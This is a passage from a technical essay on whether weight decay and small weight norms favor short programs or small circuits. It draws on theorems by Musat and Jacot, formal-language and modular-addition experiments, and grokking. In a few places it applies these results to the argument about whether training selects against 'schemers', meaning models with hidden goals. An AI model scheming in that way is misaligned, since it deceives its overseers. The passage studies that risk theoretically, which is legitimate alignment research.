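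Their theorem covers training without weight decay. Any fixed decay coefficient would stop the growth, because the penalty would eventually outweigh the improvement in fit. The example doesn't show which solutions weight decay selects, but it refutes the general claim that gradient descent reduces norms on its own. Anyone arguing that training disfavors schemers because they need large weights has to identify a source of pressure toward small norms, such as explicit weight decay or the logistic loss in Lyu and Li's theorems.

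## Theorems linking weight norm to program length and circuit size

A small weight norm can accompany few kinks in shallow networks and low rank in deep linear ones, but neither property guarantees a short description. Several recent theorems directly connect the size of the weights to the length of a logical formula or program, or to the size of a circuit. The closest connections hold for networks whose nonzero weights cannot be arbitrarily small.

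### Weights that spell out a formula

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, and whose inputs and output are true or false. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, matched such networks one-to-one with formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join AND clauses with ORs. For example, "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true" becomes

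$$(x_1 \text{ AND NOT } x_2)\ \text{ OR }\ (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)$$

Each hidden unit computes one clause. A weight of 1 means the input must be true, −1 means it must be false, and 0 means it has no effect. The bias is set so that the unit outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The second layer then joins the clauses. In the example, the two hidden units have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

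Because every nonzero weight has size 1, the squared norm of the first layer is the number of nonzero weights. This is also the length of the formula, counting each appearance of a variable, so the example has length 4. For functions of any size, the smallest squared norm with which the first layer can compute a function therefore exactly equals the length of the function's shortest DNF formula.

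A DNF formula can still be far longer than a program. Parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are true, needs a formula of length $k\,2^{k-1}$ for $k$ inputs, which is 32 for four inputs and 448 for seven.

In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) tested whether weight decay finds the short formulas. The networks had seven inputs, which allow 128 input patterns, and were trained on at most 96 of them. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on weights with only three possible values, so Mingard used a random search that accepted or rejected each change according to its effect on the error and the squared norm. With this search, a decay coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the probability of learning a function by roughly $e^{-\lambda K}$, where $K$ is now the length of the function's shortest formula. If $\lambda = 0.01$, adding 100 to that length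 makes the function less likely by a factor of $e$.

For parity of four inputs, the search with weight decay found the shortest formula, which has eight clauses, and classified every unseen pattern correctly. Weight decay also helped with parity of fewer inputs. With five or more inputs, it could not make up for how few weight settings compute parity.

### Programs instead of formulas

Musat's theorem covers a much more powerful kind of network, the looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly until one of its units signals that it has finished. Its context grows by one position at every step, so it never runs out of memory, and it can carry out any computation a program can. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, up to some maximum size.

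Let $K$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function that such a network can compute. Musat proves that, as $K$ grows,

$$\min \|\theta\|_p^p \;\sim\; \delta^p\,\frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

Here $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the absolute weights, each raised to the power $p$, so $p = 2$ gives the squared L2 norm and $p = 1$ the L1 norm. The minimum is over networks of any size that compute the function, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

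One half of the proof turns a network with few nonzero weights into a short program:

1. Suppose the network has $N$ nonzero weights. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weight do nothing, so we can remove them, which leaves about $N$ neurons at most.
2. List the positions of the nonzero weights. Recording how many lie in each row of a weight matrix takes a number of bits proportional to $N$. Giving the column of each one takes another $\log_2 N$ bits per weight.
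3. Add the values of the weights and a fixed program that can run any network from such a list.

For networks with the smallest possible norm, the positions of the nonzero weights take up most of the description, which totals about $N \log_2 N$ bits. No program for the function is shorter than $K$, so the network needs at least about $K/\log_2 K$ nonzero weights, each of which adds at least $\delta^p$ to the norm.

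The other half stores a program in the pattern of which weights are nonzero. A 10 × 10 table with five entries of $\delta$ and 95 zeros shows the principle. There are about 75 million ways to place the five entries, so the pattern can store 26 bits, more than five for each nonzero weight. In a larger table each nonzero weight has more possible positions and stores more bits. Musat chooses the table so that, for a program of $n$ bits, each nonzero weight stores close to $\log_2 n$ bits once $n$ is large enough. The rest of the network does two jobs:

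1. A reading mechanism steps through the table one entry at a time, with one counter for the row and one for the column, and copies the program into the context.
2. A fixed set of weights, the same for every program, then runs the program on the input.

For a function with a complexity of a million bits, $\log_2 K$ is about 20, so the formula gives about 50,000 weights of size $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, their squared norm would be about 500.

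The theorem depends on every nonzero weight having magnitude at least $\delta$. Because of this minimum, minimizing the norm amounts to minimizing the number of connections, at least for very complex functions. This is also why the L1 and L2 norms lead to the same formula, although they select different solutions in linear regression. If weights could be arbitrarily small, the L2 norm would favor many tiny connections over one large one, as it does with identical inputs.

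Many networks have a much larger norm than the minimum needed to compute the same function. For instance, the layer of a million ones has a large norm, but a looped network with few weights could produce the same sums by running a short program.

### Finite sizes and small differences

The ratio in the theorem approaches 1 very slowly. At a million bits, Musat's construction of the table uses about 375,000 nonzero entries, while the simple formula gives 50,000. At a billion bits, the construction still uses about three times as many as the formula gives.

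The reading mechanism adds even more to the squared norm, because many of its weights have size 1. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a million bits, the stored pattern contributes about 3,800 and the reading mechanism about 22,700, compared with the formula's 500. A cleverer construction might have a smaller norm, but the theorem does not establish how much smaller.

A ratio that approaches 1 also gives little information about small differences. Suppose two models each have a complexity of about a billion bits, and one has a goal that takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe. That difference is a millionth of the total, so either model could have the smaller norm without contradicting the theorem. The simplicity argument about schemers concerns this kind of small difference between goals, so the theorem cannot settle it.

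Musat stresses that the result concerns the global optimum and doesn't cover the dynamics of training. No training method can reach that optimum for every function, because such a method could be used to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can do in general.

The theorem also does not cover a single pass through an ordinary transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped networks with fixed-precision weights, and suggests how to adapt the construction to models that loop by writing out intermediate text.

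### Generalization and the right amount of decay

The list of nonzero weights also gives a bound on test error. Write $S = \|\theta\|_p^p/\delta^p$, which is at least the number of nonzero weights. Suppose a looped transformer fits $m$ training examples exactly and always halts. With probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ over the choice of examples, its error rate on new ones is below

$$\frac{S\log_2 S + cS + \ln(1/\epsilon)}{m}$$

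for some constant $c$. Unlike the bounds for deep networks in an earlier section, this one contains no product over layers. The total number of weights doesn't appear either, since zeros cost nothing. The bound still requires a lot of data. With $S = 50{,}000$, the first term alone is about 780,000, so guaranteeing an error rate below 10% takes at least 7.8 million examples.

Musat also proves that minimizing the loss plus a norm penalty can compress data almost as well as the best program, in the limit of very complex tasks. Measure the loss as the number of bits needed to encode the training data with the network's predictions, and add $\lambda\|\theta\|_p^p$. If $B$ is the length of the shortest combined description of a function and the data, the penalty needs the strength

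$$\lambda \approx \frac{\log_2 B}{\delta^p}$$

Each weight of size $\delta$ then counts as $\log_2 B$ bits, about as many as it takes to record its position. This is about 20 bits if $B$ is a million and 30 if $B$ is a billion. The right amount of decay therefore depends on how complex the answer is, but a rough estimate is enough because only the logarithm matters. This result also assumes that training finds the global optimum.

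### Random weights and short programs

If short programs take up more of weight space, as the commenter on Vendrov's post argued, random weights in a looped transformer might reproduce the universal prior, which makes a function half as probable for every extra bit in its shortest program. Musat obtained a partial negative result, which assumes that every weight is an independent draw from the same distribution and that the network grows without limit. There are two cases:

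- If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare.
- If that number stays bounded, almost every network produces no output at all. To produce any, some neuron must have both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight into the unit that triggers output. If the expected number is 100 out of a million weights, at most 2% of the networks ever produce an output or halt.

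Musat's result shows that "random small weights usually compute short programs" does not follow directly from "short programs need only small norms". It leaves open whether large random networks of the first kind might still favor short programs in some useful way.

The evidence for ordinary networks favors the commenter more. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied which functions a network computes before training and found a preference for simple ones. Mingard describes this preference as an upper limit on a function's probability, with the limit falling exponentially as the function's complexity rises. Changing the spread of the initial weights can weaken the preference, and the networks then generalize poorly.

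An upper limit still allows simple functions to be rare. Mingard drew 100 million random four-input networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and found all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas were generally far more common, but parity was much rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length. The share of weight space that computes a function therefore depends on more than the smallest norm needed to compute it.

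### Circuits and residual networks

Jacot's theorem uses binary circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit has no loops, so a short program that runs for a long time may need a very large circuit. Circuit size therefore reflects both running time and program length. Jacot expects the smallest circuit to be a worse guide than the shortest program mainly on tasks where the program's running time far exceeds its length.

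A circuit works with binary digits, so it can only approximate a function of real numbers. Jacot classifies functions by how quickly the smallest circuit grows as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If the number of gates grows as $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma = 3$, halving the error takes eight times as many gates. Monte Carlo estimation, which averages random samples, needs four times as many samples to halve its error, so its exponent is 2. Jacot calls the range $\gamma > 2$ "harder than Monte Carlo". Jacot estimates that the task language models perform has an exponent of about 18, based on the rate at which they improve with more data.

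In this range, a circuit can approximate the average of a thousand functions by using a random sample of them, computing many roughly and a few accurately. If circuit size is suitably scaled, the size needed for the average is at most a constant times the average size needed for the individual functions, however many functions there are. Jacot describes this as convexity up to a constant. Convex problems are usually much easier to optimize than the problem of finding the smallest circuit, for which no known algorithm does much better than trying every possibility.

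To connect circuits to residual networks, Jacot measures how many of a network's connections one could remove. A simplified version of the measure is

$$R = \sum_i |w_i|\,s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of the output's response to a small change in the weight $w_i$. This is an L1 norm in which weights with more influence on the output count for more. Now delete connections at random, keep the important ones more often, and enlarge those that remain to compensate. For an error of $\varepsilon$, about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ connections are enough. With $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 connections, however many the network had originally. The simplified argument ignores some effects of removing many connections at once, so the actual proof uses a more complicated measure based on worst-case sensitivity.

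The theorem bounds circuit size and $R$ in terms of each other. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it works as follows for any exponent $\omega > 1$:

1. If circuits with $\varepsilon^{-\omega}$ gates approximate a smooth enough function, residual networks with $R = \varepsilon^{1-\omega}$ can approximate it too.
2. Pruning those networks and converting them back gives circuits with $R^2/\varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^{-2\omega}$ gates.

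For $\omega = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a circuit of 1,000 gates becomes a network with $R = 100$, and converting that network back into a circuit can take a million gates. Minimizing $R$ therefore guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. Jacot suspects that the gap is this large only if the intermediate steps of the computation are highly irregular, and gives a much smaller gap for compositions of smooth functions.

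Smoothness matters because ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, while circuits can compute functions with sudden jumps. For example, a few gates can decide whether a number is at least 0.5, but the output jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, so no continuous function stays close to it everywhere. $R$ therefore measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness.

Jacot's measure also differs from the L2 norm. The simplified $R$, like the path norm, does not change when a ReLU neuron's input and output weights are rescaled to compensate for each other. Using weight decay therefore does not guarantee that training minimizes $R$, and Jacot has not yet proved that it does. Jacot's preliminary work suggests that the main difficulty will be showing that gradient descent escapes saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss could still fall.

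### Objectives designed to match description length

Shaw and colleagues chose the description length first, then designed a training objective to match it. Like Musat, they built a transformer that runs a stored program, but they stored the program in a series of learned vectors placed before the input. The other weights act as a fixed interpreter. Their guarantee holds to within a constant number of bits, which is tighter than Musat's guarantee, which bounds only a ratio.

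They also calculated code lengths for simpler codes. If the weights take only a few values, the layers share their weights, and the number of program vectors is adjustable, the network's code is longer than the program by only the logarithm of the available memory plus a constant. If the number of vectors is fixed, the code length grows with the available memory even when the program is short. If the layers don't share weights, the code length also grows with the number of layers.

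Storing the program in the feed-forward layers takes many bits under these codes, because the number of weights in their construction grows with the square of the program's length. Musat's table grows almost as fast, but nearly all its entries are zero and add nothing to the norm.

To find out why training had missed the short code for parity, Shaw and colleagues trained a smaller network to copy its input. Their hand-built solution used a mixture of several narrow peaks. When training started from random weights, the mixture collapsed into a single peak, which they consider a likely cause of the failure. A single peak does little to favor repeating several distinct values, so the collapsed mixture is much closer to the Gaussian code behind weight decay.

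## Tasks on which the smallest norm and the shortest description disagree

The theorems of Musat and Jacot relate weight norm to program length or circuit size only up to a slowly shrinking ratio or a square. The network with the smallest norm on a particular task can therefore be quite different from the one with the shortest description. Experiments on formal languages, a theorem about modular addition and three constructed examples show how large the difference can be and what causes it.

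### Formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as $a^nb^n$, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with a small network that already solved the task perfectly for each of six such languages, then continued training from that network with different penalties on its weights or its code length.

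Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, argues that a good training objective should keep a perfect network or replace it with one at least as good. Comparing every possible network is infeasible, but one can start training at a known solution and see whether training moves away from it.

Besides $a^nb^n$, the languages were $a^nb^nc^n$, matched parentheses (Dyck-1), matched parentheses and square brackets (Dyck-2), nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". The networks were recurrent, which means they read a string one symbol at a time and feed some of their outputs back in at the next step. Their task was to predict the next symbol. A perfect network gives every symbol exactly the probability that the grammar gives it.

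The description-length penalty counts the bits needed to list a network's units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a fraction. This penalty has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score better. The table shows the runs in which only weights and biases could change. Excess loss is the percentage by which test loss exceeds the theoretical optimum.

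| Language | Code length in bits, start and after L2 | Squared norm, start and after L2 | Excess loss after L2 | Code length with description-length penalty | Excess loss with description-length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 139, 268 | 15.0, 4.4 | 0.1% | 139 | 0.1% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 241, 445 | 16.4, 5.8 | 0.0% | 239 | 0.0% |
| Dyck-1 | 113, 408 | 15.0, 5.3 | 1.2% | 113 | 0.1% |
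| Dyck-2 | 579, 1,426 | 35.1, 29.4 | 11.2% | 490 | 0.0% |
| Nested sums | 967, 1,553 | 54.7, 17.7 | 5.1% | 635 | 0.1% |
| English fragment | 870, 1,704 | 61.0, 19.6 | 39.3% | 552 | 0.8% |

In all six languages, the network chosen under the L2 penalty had a smaller norm than the perfect network and fitted the 500 training strings better. Its sum of training loss and squared norm is therefore lower than the perfect network's, whatever the decay coefficient. But the perfect network has the shorter total description length. On the English fragment, the L2 network's better fit saved 50 bits on the training strings, but encoding the network itself took 834 more bits than encoding the perfect one.

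The effect varied widely between languages. On the two simplest languages, the L2 network was almost perfect. On the English fragment, it did no better than a network trained without a penalty, which had an excess loss of 38.4%, compared with 12.7% for the L1 network. On the last three languages, the L2 networks gave zero probability to some symbols that the grammar allows. This makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced the zeros with $10^{-10}$, and the exact percentages depend partly on that choice. They also used a single random seed and compared only particular settings of the weights. Other weights might compute the perfect solution with a smaller norm than the network they started from.

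### How small weights can store accidents of the data

A random sample of 500 strings never matches the grammar's probabilities exactly. Some lengths appear slightly too often, and a network can lower its training loss by fitting these chance differences. This usually requires finely adjusted weights. The squared norm depends only on the size of each weight, so fine adjustments add almost nothing to it, however many digits they require.

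In an extreme example from Abudy, someone could convert *War and Peace* into bits and store them as the digits after the decimal point of a single weight. The weight would stay below 1, and so would its contribution to the squared norm. Real weights have limited precision, but a large network could spread the book over many of them.

The fraction code penalizes weights that take more digits to write as fractions. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, whose numerator and denominator have 5 binary digits in total, while 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which has 27. The L2 penalty on 0.02234 is nevertheless about 20 times smaller than on 0.1.

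In a second set of runs, the search could also add or remove units and connections. The squared norm of the L2 network for Dyck-1 rose from 15.0 to 24.7, and its code grew from 113 to 1,140 bits. The final network encoded the training strings in 65 fewer bits. With a decay coefficient of 1, the penalty rises by only about 10, so the change still lowers the total loss. Here the original network did have the smaller norm, but the penalty was too weak to prevent overfitting.

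The description-length penalty did not always keep the perfect solution either. For Dyck-2, it replaced the 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that was 2.0% worse than the optimum on the test set. The new network was 252 bits shorter and needed only 9 more bits to encode the training strings. With more training strings, the loss in fit would grow while the saving in network length stayed the same.

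Gradient descent moved away from the perfect networks too. Abudy and colleagues could test it on three languages, without the description-length penalty. On $a^nb^nc^n$, the excess loss was 2.1% after training with L2 and 0.1% after training without a penalty. On Dyck-1, where the starting network was 0.8% above the optimum, the excess loss was 4.4% with L2 and 1.0% without a penalty. The L2 penalty increased the loss in these runs because the hand-built solutions rely on some large weights, which the penalty shrinks.

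The code lengths from these runs are less informative, because the code for the Dyck-1 weights grew from 148 to about 4,900 bits with or without the L2 penalty. Almost any gradient step turns a round number into a long decimal, and the fraction code includes every digit even if rounding would change nothing. Hinton and van Camp's method of adding noise to the weights avoids this problem because it uses fewer bits for weights that tolerate imprecision.

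### Modular addition

In addition modulo $p$, numbers wrap around as on a clock. With $p = 12$, for example, 8 + 7 = 3. One way for a network to compute $a + b$ is to give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_k s_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Each $k$ is a frequency, the number of full waves that fit into one turn of the clock, and $s_k$ is its strength in the network. If $p$ is an odd prime, there are $(p-1)/2$ distinct frequencies. One frequency is enough to get every answer right, because the cosine reaches 1 only at the correct $c$.

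The smallest norm nevertheless calls for all of them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. In a network with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and the largest possible margin for its norm, every neuron uses exactly one frequency, and every frequency has at least one neuron. The largest normalized margin is

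$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}$$

The score formula shows why more frequencies help. Let $p = 23$, which has 11 frequencies, and let the strengths add up to 1. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors on the clock score 0.963, so the margin is 0.037. With all 11 at equal strength, the waves almost cancel at every wrong answer. Each wrong answer then scores −1/22, so the margin is 1.045.

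| Frequencies used | Margin at total strength 1 | Norm needed for the same margin, relative to using all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 3.04 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.417 | 1.36 |
| All 11 | 1.045 | 1 |

The norm grows only as the cube root of the required strength, because a neuron of this kind multiplies three weights. Using only two well-chosen frequencies gives a norm within 36% of the smallest.

If a code lists every neuron, the description is shortest for a network that uses one frequency. Morwani and colleagues' construction uses eight neurons per frequency, so it needs 8 neurons for one frequency and 88 for all 11, which makes the list 11 times as long. In a programming language, the difference almost disappears, because "repeat for every frequency from 1 to 11" is hardly longer than "use frequency 1". All these networks also give the same answers, so the disagreement is about how many neurons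 a network has, and hardly at all about the Kolmogorov complexity of what it computes.

The theorem measures size by taking the L2 norm of each neuron's weights, cubing these norms, adding the cubes and taking the cube root. The ordinary L2 norm would be smaller for one strong squaring neuron than for several weak ones with the same combined strength. For example, a single neuron of norm 1.26 is as strong as two of norm 1, but its squared norm is 1.6, while theirs add up to 2. ReLU neurons multiply only two weights together, so for them the ordinary L2 norm is the natural counterpart of the theorem's norm. Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 71 with an L2 penalty, and its neurons spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies.

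Experiments with fixed weights support the same conclusion. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built networks for $p = 23$ with 128 neurons and the same weight scale, and varied only the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and about $7\times10^{-15}$ with all 11.

Training does not always go that far. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained on addition modulo 31 rely on a small set of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a network can still have a reasonable margin if its number of random frequencies is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. Adding more frequencies beyond that reduces the norm only a little.

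### Copying a hundred numbers

The 100 × 100 identity matrix copies 100 inputs to 100 outputs. One short line of code can generate it, but its squared norm is 100. The outer product of two random vectors of length 1, each with 100 entries, is a rank-1 matrix with a squared norm of only 1. Writing it down takes about 200 random numbers, or 1,600 bits at 8 bits each. The random matrix is therefore simpler than the identity when measured by weight norm, even though its description is much longer.

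The comparison may seem unfair, because the random matrix produces much smaller outputs. Multiplying it by 10 gives both matrices the same norm in a single layer. In a deep linear network, the formula $L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$ then gives these squared norms:

| Layers | Identity | Random matrix of norm 1 | Random matrix of norm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 15.8 |

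Depth makes the disagreement worse, because every layer has to pass on all 100 numbers separately and the norm counts each of the 100 identical weights in full.

A residual connection reverses the ranking. If a layer outputs its input plus $Wx$, it computes the identity with $W = 0$, which has a norm of 0. To compute the random matrix of norm 1, $W$ must also cancel the copied input, which gives it a squared norm of about 101. Sharing weights also reduces the norm needed for copying. A network that applies the same weight of 1 to each input in turn has a squared norm of 1 for the whole copying operation. So a repetitive rule like copying can have the smaller norm if the architecture already contains the repetition.

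### A steep slope

Suppose a network has to multiply its input by 1,000. Writing down that number takes about 10 bits, but a single weight of 1,000 has a squared norm of a million. A deep linear network with a chain of $L$ weights can multiply its input by $s$ with a squared norm of only $L s^{2/L}$.

| Weights in the chain | Size of each weight | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
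| 2 | 31.6 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 126 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| 14 | 1.6 | 37.6 |
| 50 | 1.15 | 65.9 |

To find the best depth, set the derivative of $L s^{2/L}$ with respect to $L$ to zero. This gives $L = 2\ln s$, or 13.8 for a slope of 1,000. Each weight is then $\sqrt e \approx 1.65$, and the squared norm is

$$2e\ln s \approx 3.77\,\log_2 s$$

At the depth that minimizes the squared norm, doubling the slope adds 3.77 to the squared norm and one bit to the slope's description. The squared norm is therefore proportional to the number of bits in the slope. With two weights, doubling the slope would double the squared norm.

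The depth that suits this slope may not suit the rest of the network, because a plain chain needs a weight of 1 in every layer that only copies its input. Residual networks don't have this problem. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by two weights and adds the result to the input. The squared norm for a slope of 1,000 is then 19.9 with ten layers and approaches $2\ln s = 13.8$ as layers are added. This limit is again proportional to the number of bits, and adding layers never increases the norm.

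The norm agrees only with the length of a number written out in binary. The slope $2^{1000}$ has a very short program, but a plain chain needs a squared norm of about 3,770 to represent it, even at the best depth. The agreement also fails for small slopes. Describing 1/1,000 takes about as many bits as describing 1,000, but a single weight of 0.001 has a squared norm of a millionth. The networks trained on formal languages could exploit the same loophole.

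### A hash function

A hash function scrambles its input into an output that looks random, usually by repeating a short mixing step. If that step uses 5,000 logic gates and repeats a million times, the program is still short, because it contains the step only once and stores the number of repetitions in 20 bits.

A network without loops needs a separate copy of the step for each repetition, for a total of 5 billion gates. A ReLU neuron can compute "$x_1$ AND $x_2$" as $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, using two weights of 1, which add 2 to the squared norm. If every gate adds about as much, the squared norm is around 10 billion. A looped network needs one copy of the step, with a squared norm of about 10,000, plus a small counter. Doubling the number of repetitions adds one bit to the program and another 10 billion to the squared norm of the network without loops.

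These figures are for the obvious construction, and a smaller circuit might exist. Designers of hash functions try to rule out shortcuts, but that doesn't prove none exists. Short inputs always allow one, because a network could store all the answers in a table, however long the program runs. A 20-bit input, for example, has only about a million possible values. Such a table is not feasible for 256-bit inputs.

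Extra layers help only by making room for more steps. A network of 100 layers can't run a million steps that must follow one another, unless a shortcut exists. For such a network, weight norm should be compared with circuit size, as in Jacot's theorem. Musat needs loops because a network with bounded depth or memory cannot run every program.

### What remains in deep and looped networks

The smallest norm and the shortest description disagree for four reasons. The norm depends on the magnitude of the weights instead of their information content, it can be lower when the network is redundant, it counts every copy of a repeated structure, and in a network without loops it increases with running time.

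| Cause | Examples | Deep network without loops | Looped network with fixed-precision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | Steep slope, precise small weights | Large slopes become cheap, but precise small weights stay almost free | Each weight can store only a limited number of bits |
| Redundancy | Duplicated inputs, extra frequencies | Weaker | Small for very complex functions |
| Repeated structure | Identity matrix | Remains, unless the architecture copies or shares weights | Mostly disappears, if the loop can reuse the structure |
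| Running time | Hash function | Remains | Disappears |

Redundancy still lowers the norm in deeper networks, but by less. For a signal repeated across 100 inputs, spreading the weight evenly divides the squared norm by 100 in a single layer, but only reduces it from 10 to 6.3 in a linear network with ten layers. Depth probably also favors using fewer frequencies in modular addition, because each frequency needs two numbers, a sine and a cosine, and a plain deep network needs weights in every layer to copy both. Morwani and colleagues' theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't establish whether this happens in deeper ones.

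Fixed precision matters as much as loops do, because it sets a minimum magnitude for nonzero weights. If that minimum is very small, spreading a computation over many tiny weights keeps lowering the norm unless the function is extremely complex. Even a weight stored in 16 bits can hold far more information than one would guess from its magnitude.

An ordinary transformer falls between the last two columns. It applies the same weights at every position in a text, so a computation repeated across positions adds to the norm only once, and its residual connections copy information without using weights. But a computation repeated across layers needs a new set of weights for each layer. A language model that writes out intermediate steps also has a loop, because every new token passes through the same weights. Musat cites proofs that transformers used in this way can run any program, even with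 fixed-precision weights. Longer running time therefore increases the norm mainly for computations that a language model has to do within a single token.

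## Grokking and the replacement of memorization by a general algorithm

Grokking is generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. It is the best-studied case of training replacing one solution with another that fits the same examples. Many researchers attribute the replacement to weight decay because the later solution usually has a smaller weight norm.

### A delay of almost a million steps

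In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables, such as the table of all divisions modulo 97. Every number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn how the numbers relate only from the examples. In the best-known run, a two-layer transformer trained on half of the division table answered almost all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only after nearly a million.

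The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. For networks trained on 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of permutations of five objects, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With large training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

Of the changes to training that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped the most. It more than halved the number of examples needed to generalize, compared with most of the other changes. Pulling the weights toward their random starting values instead of toward zero also helped, but less. Power and colleagues therefore suspected that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Their best-known run used no weight decay because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin.

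### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830 examples. They used full-batch AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, which gives a decay timescale of 1,000 steps. The runs lasted 40,000 steps, or 40 timescales, far more timescales than the language model runs discussed later. The networks generalized after about 10,000 steps.

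The trained networks add numbers by adding angles:

1. The input layer turns each number $a$ into the angle $2\pi k a/113$ and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It does this for a few frequencies $k$.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the sines and cosines of the two angles into the sine and cosine of their sum, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
3. The output layer uses these to compute the sum of cosines given in the previous section, which is largest for the correct answer.

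In the earlier clock example, 8 + 7 = 3, the two angles are 240° and 210°. They add up to 450°, a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3. The rotation handles the wraparound automatically.

The main network used five of the 56 available frequencies. Of its 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the loss rose sharply. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The network had therefore learned this algorithm, and the rest of its output was mostly noise. If the maximum-margin result for one-hidden-layer networks carries over to transformers, this is not exactly the solution with the smallest norm, because that solution uses all frequencies.

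### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the final network used, they could measure how much the network relied on them at every earlier step. They computed the training loss with those frequencies removed, which rises as the network comes to depend on the general algorithm. They also computed the loss using only those frequencies, which falls as the algorithm starts to work on its own.

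| Phase | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls without any use of the final frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network relies more and more on the final frequencies, the squared norm falls steadily, and test loss stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The squared norm and the test loss both drop sharply |

The jump in test accuracy comes at the end of a gradual process. The general algorithm is in place before the jump, but the memorizing weights distort the network's answers to new inputs until weight decay removes them. In similar experiments, He and colleagues also found that the norm rises rapidly during memorization. They divide the period after memorization into two stages of generalization and report that weight decay reduces the number of frequencies the network uses.

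Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalized without some form of regularization. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay, but an L1 penalty did not. They suggest that weight decay and dropout both favor spreading computation over many neurons, as the rotation algorithm requires, while an L1 penalty concentrates it in a few. But they tried only L1 coefficients of 1, 10 and 100, so a weaker penalty might still work.

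### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) addresses why weight decay would favor the rotation algorithm over memorized answers. It starts from a trade-off between the loss and the weight penalty. Once a classifier is correct, increasing its scores keeps lowering the loss, but this requires larger weights, which raise the penalty. Training settles where any further growth in norm would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss.

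Now suppose the network contains two circuits that give the same scores on the training examples. The circuit that produces larger scores for a given norm is the more efficient one. The network can keep its scores and lower its penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other. According to Varma and colleagues, three ingredients are enough for grokking:

1. Both a memorizing circuit and a general circuit can fit the training data, but only the general one works on new inputs.
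2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. The general circuit takes longer to learn.

Their simplified model predicts how the network divides its output between the circuits. Let $w$ be the strength of a circuit and $P$ its norm at strength 1. In a network with $\kappa$ layers, multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$, so a circuit of strength $w$ has norm $w^{1/\kappa}P$. The loss depends only on the total strength of the two circuits, while the penalty is proportional to

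$$w_{\text{gen}}^{2/\kappa}P_{\text{gen}}^2 + w_{\text{mem}}^{2/\kappa}P_{\text{mem}}^2$$

For a fixed total strength and $\kappa < 2$, the penalty is smallest when

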